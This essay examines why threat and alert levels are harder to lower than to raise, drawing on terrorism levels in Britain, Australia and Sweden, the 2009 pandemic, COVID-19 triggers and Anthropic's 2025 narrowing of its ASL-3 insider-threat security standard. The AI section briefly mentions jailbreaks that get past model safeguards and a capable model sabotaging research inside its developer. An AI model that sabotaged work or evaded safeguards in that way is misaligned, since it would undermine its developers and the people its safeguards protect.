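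Australia's experience shows how lowering a threat level can be harder to defend than raising it. Its domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, lowered the terrorism threat level in 2022 and raised it again in August 2024. In *National Terrorism Threat Level*, ASIO's head, Burgess (2024), announced the rise and defended the earlier decision to lower the level. In December 2025, while the level was high, an attack on a Jewish event at Bondi Beach in Sydney killed 15 people. Xinhua's *Australia facing unprecedented number of terror threats* (2026) reports Burgess's reply that counter-terrorism resources had grown since the level went up.

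### What a quiet period proves

Even an official who cared nothing about blame would find it hard to know when to lower a level, because a quiet period may mean that the precautions are working. Suppose it is equally likely that a terrorist group has collapsed or that it is still active but the police stop most of its plots. The chance of an attack in any six months is 1% if the group has collapsed and 5% if it hasn't. After two years without an attack, the probability that it has collapsed is

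$$\frac{0.99^4}{0.99^4 + 0.95^4} \approx 54\%$$

Two quiet years have changed the estimate by only four percentage points. Officials can learn more by counting plots. If an active group would start about two plots a year and the police would notice them, one year without a plot would raise the probability that the group has collapsed to about 88%.

### How long countries have kept levels high

The table shows when three countries lowered a raised level and the reasons they gave. The British reasons come from the 2019 police announcement and Patel's two *Security Update* statements to Parliament as Home Secretary (2021, 2022). The Australian reasons come from the Department of Home Affairs' *National terrorism threat level* (2022). The Swedish reasons come from the Government of Sweden's *Swedish Security Service lowers terrorist threat level* (2025) and the Swedish Security Service's *Decrease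 in the terrorist threat level from high to elevated* (2025).

| Raised level | In force | Reason for lowering it | Raised again |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, severe | August 2014 – November 2019 | "Positive developments" in reducing the threat | November 2020 |
| UK, severe | November 2020 – February 2021 | Attacks in Europe had lost momentum | November 2021 |
| UK, severe | November 2021 – February 2022 | Threat was similar to that before two recent attacks | April 2026 |
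| Australia, probable | September 2014 – November 2022 | Fewer extremists intended to attack | August 2024 |
| Sweden, high | November 2015 – March 2016 | Not stated in these announcements | August 2023 |
| Sweden, high | August 2023 – May 2025 | Weaker propaganda, fewer reports of planned attacks, effective countermeasures | Not by January 2026 |

(Britain also went to critical twice in 2017, for a few days each time.)

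A long spell at a high level does not prove that levels are harder to lower than to raise. British police and intelligence agencies stopped 24 planned attacks between March 2017 and November 2019, or about one every six weeks, so "severe" was easy to justify. Since then the British level has come down fairly readily, and it was severe for only about 11 of the 83 months to September 2026.

The evidence that levels rise more easily than they fall is stronger at the bottom of the scales. Britain's level has never been "low" or "moderate", the two levels below "substantial", since the government began publishing it in 2006, according to Q Radio's *How the UK's terror threat levels work*. Sweden has not been below the third of its five levels since late 2010. In Northern Ireland, the separate level for domestic terrorism stayed at severe from 2010 until March 2022, when MI5's *Threat level to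 Northern Ireland from Northern Ireland Related Terrorism lowered* (2022) announced its first reduction. The level went back up a year later and came down again in 2024.

Sweden's second period at "high" also ended slowly. When the Security Service lowered the level in May 2025, it said the threat of attack from violent Islamism had been decreasing since late 2023. The threat had begun to fall within months of the level being raised, but the service took about another year and a half to lower the level. Some of that delay was probably reasonable, since the decline was gradual and the service could not know at the start that it would continue.

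An attack is an obvious occasion for officials to raise a level, but no comparable event marks the time to lower it. JTAC raised the level to severe in November 2021 after two attacks in quick succession, then judged three months later that the underlying threat was much the same as before the attacks. In 2026, the threat had been growing for some time, according to the government's *UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE* (2026), but JTAC raised the level only after the stabbings in Golders Green.

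A level's definition can also make it hard to lower. Burgess defines "probable" as a better than even chance of an attack, *or of attack planning*, within a year. If plots arise at random, the chance of at least one in a year falls below half only when they average fewer than 0.7 a year. Australian authorities disrupted 24 attacks in the decade to August 2024, or 2.4 a year. At that rate, the chance is about 91%, and plots would have to become less than a third as common for the level to fall.

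The level above "probable" is "expected", which requires intelligence about a specific attack. In June 2026 Burgess said that politically motivated violence was becoming more likely than "probable" suggested, but ASIO had no such intelligence, so it left the level at "probable". *Australia's security environment degrading, spy chief warns* (Jose, 2026) reports Burgess's view that the level did not capture several threats building on one another. A level can therefore be slow to rise as well as slow to fall if the steps between levels are far apart.

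### The end of the 2009 pandemic

WHO kept swine flu at phase 6 for 14 months. Director-General Margaret Chan announced on 10 August 2010 that the virus had largely run its course, as Mara reported.

Some of the wait was justified. Flu usually peaks in winter, and the southern hemisphere's winter runs from June to August, so an announcement in the northern spring might have come just before another large wave.

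WHO raised the level to phase 6 because the virus was causing sustained outbreaks in more than one region. But a pandemic flu virus often keeps circulating as seasonal flu, as this one did, and then it meets the same condition every year. WHO therefore couldn't use that condition to decide when to leave phase 6, so officials had to judge when the virus was behaving like ordinary flu.

### Defaults, expiry dates and reviews

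The American task force recommended a "forcing mechanism" that would automatically return an alert to the lowest level, "guarded", within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it higher. It did so because it thought the Department of Homeland Security would always find it difficult to lower a level on its own.

If an alert expires by default, officials have to justify renewing it rather than lowering it. In the example above, suppose that an attack after a scheduled expiry brings 30 units of blame instead of 100, because nobody chose that moment to lower the alert. Suppose also that renewing the alert itself brings 3 units instead of 1, because it requires a written case. The expected blame is then 1.5 for letting the alert lapse and 3.4 for renewing it, so the official will let it lapse, which is also the better choice for the public.

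Automatic expiry only works if renewal takes real effort. An official who kept an alert going for a year under the 15-day rule would have to renew it about 24 times, and by the tenth renewal might just copy the previous written case. The bulletins that followed the colour code carried expiry dates, but in 2021 and 2022 the department repeatedly replaced old bulletins with new ones. Plotters can also learn from a published expiry period how long they may need to wait.

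British threat levels have no expiry date, according to the government's page *Terrorism and national emergencies*. JTAC formally reviews the level every six months, and also reviews it whenever new information calls for it. Analysts must look at the evidence again at each review, but the existing level stays in place if they can't agree. If JTAC kept to that timetable, it held about ten formal reviews during the five years at severe that ended in 2019.

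Sweden comes closer to a renewal. In January 2026 the head of its Security Service decided again to keep the level at three, drawing on a new one-year assessment, according to the Swedish Security Service's *The elevated terrorist threat level remains due to the serious security situation* (2026). An official therefore had to take responsibility for leaving the level unchanged.

### Separate triggers for on and off

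When officials can measure the danger, they can set the condition for lowering a level in advance. The simplest rule raises and lowers the level at the same threshold, but this makes the level switch back and forth when the measurement hovers near that threshold.

In March 2020 Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Report 9*, a modelling study of how Britain could respond to COVID-19. One simulated policy switched on when Great Britain had 100 new intensive care cases in a week and off when the weekly figure fell below 50. While it was on, schools and universities closed and the whole population reduced its social contacts. Other measures, such as isolating people with symptoms, stayed in force throughout.

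Suppose the weekly figures are 96, 104, 97, 103 and 98. With a single threshold of 100, schools would close in the second week, reopen in the third, close in the fourth and reopen in the fifth. If they closed above 100 but reopened only below 50, they would close in the second week and stay closed through the fifth.

The epidemic hardly changes during those five weeks. If cases arise independently at an average of 100 a week, chance alone will often move the count by 10 in either direction. Closing schools can't explain the fall from 104 to 97, because people who catch the virus usually take more than a week to reach intensive care. A count below 50 differs from the average by about five times the typical chance variation, so it almost certainly means the epidemic has shrunk.

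One might expect the lower "off" trigger to keep the country closed for a larger share of the time. In a simple model it does not. Let D be the time that cases take to double when schools are open, and H the time they take to halve when schools are closed. Over a full cycle, cases rise and fall by the same factor, so the share of time spent closed is

$$\frac{H}{H + D}$$

If cases take twice as long to halve as to double, restrictions are in force two thirds of the time, wherever the triggers are set. In one scenario in *Report 9*, by Ferguson and colleagues, restrictions were in force for about that share of the time. The report also found that lowering the "off" trigger reduced deaths and made each period of restrictions longer, but did not affect the share of time spent under restrictions.

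Hysteresis deliberately holds the level up after the figures have dropped below 100, so it does not remove a ratchet by itself. It helps because everyone knows in advance that the restrictions should end at 50, and an official who wants to keep them below that number has to explain why. JTAC has no equivalent number, so the nearest substitute for a level based on judgement is a default or an expiry date.

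### Changing what a level requires

A rule that makes levels easier to lower will sometimes lower them too soon. Officials can also ease a response without changing the level. South Korea did this in 2021, when the top level of its new COVID-19 scale was milder than the top level of the old scale, and Anthropic has been accused of doing something similar.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed the security part of its ASL-3 standard, which is meant to stop criminals and other attackers from stealing a model's weights. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, dates the announcement that ASL-3 was in force to 22 May, eight days later. (Anthropic activated the standard as a precaution, before it had established that the new model needed it.)

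The earlier version already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who had permanent access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic still promised to guard against employees without such access.

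Anthropic gave a separate reason for each danger ASL-3 was meant to address. It said the biological weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) than through theft. Few employees were in a position to steal the weights, so they added little to this risk. A model able to do a junior researcher's job was dangerous mainly because it might sabotage work inside the company, which it could do without being stolen. On its policy page, Anthropic called the change a "minor revision".

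Critics replied that outsiders could not tell how many employees the exclusion covered, and that the number might be large if most technical staff could request access. Outside hackers also often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that does not protect against its own staff may find it harder to keep out the criminal gangs that ASL-3 still requires it to guard against. A thief might also steal the model for commercial reasons, then let copies spread to people who would misuse it.

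The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic lowered the standard because its security did not meet the old one. Anthropic might instead have met the old standard temporarily, with measures too burdensome to keep up. It also published the change and its reasons, which a company trying to hide a failure would be less likely to do. But nobody outside the company could check whether it had met the old standard. The change makes the label less valuable, because "ASL-3" was a less demanding standard on 22 May than on 13 May.

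Anthropic's argument is reasonable for beginners seeking help with a weapon, because they are unlikely to recruit one of its engineers. It is weaker for automated research, because a stolen model could speed up a less careful developer's work. The same standard also had to protect every later model until one reached the next threshold. Anthropic would have been more convincing if it had changed the standard months earlier, or had asked an outside auditor to report whether it met the old standard on the day of the change.

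### Can a capability level fall?

Alert levels for hurricanes and epidemics can fall when the hazard subsides, but a trained model does not lose its abilities. It may even gain some as people find better ways to prompt it and connect it to new tools, so Anthropic's 2025 policy called for fresh tests after six months of such improvements, even without a new model. A level keyed strictly to capability can therefore fall only if the developer withdraws the model or finds that it overestimated the model's abilities.

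However, the harm a model could cause can fall. In the earlier example, a model added 10,000 expected deaths a year by helping people make a biological weapon. If better vaccines cut the deaths from each attack by 90%, the figure would fall to 1,000, even though the model would score the same on every test. This would lower a level keyed to risk but not one keyed to capability.

Anthropic's 2025 policy listed cyberattacks as a danger to watch but set no threshold for them, partly because defenders might use the same abilities to find and repair weaknesses first. For biological weapons, Anthropic saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement" in defence. It also compared a model's help with what people could find online in 2023. This fixed baseline usefully keeps the level from falling merely because other companies release equally dangerous models.

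The policy required Anthropic to reapprove its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, but it did not specify what improvement in defences would justify relaxing them. A developer could set such a condition in advance, for example that most companies selling synthetic DNA screen their orders and that independent testers have failed to get round the screening. It could then relax the filters on its own website first, because it can restore them within hours if the defences turn out to be worse than expected. It should be much slower to relax security around the model weights, because it can't recover a stolen copy.
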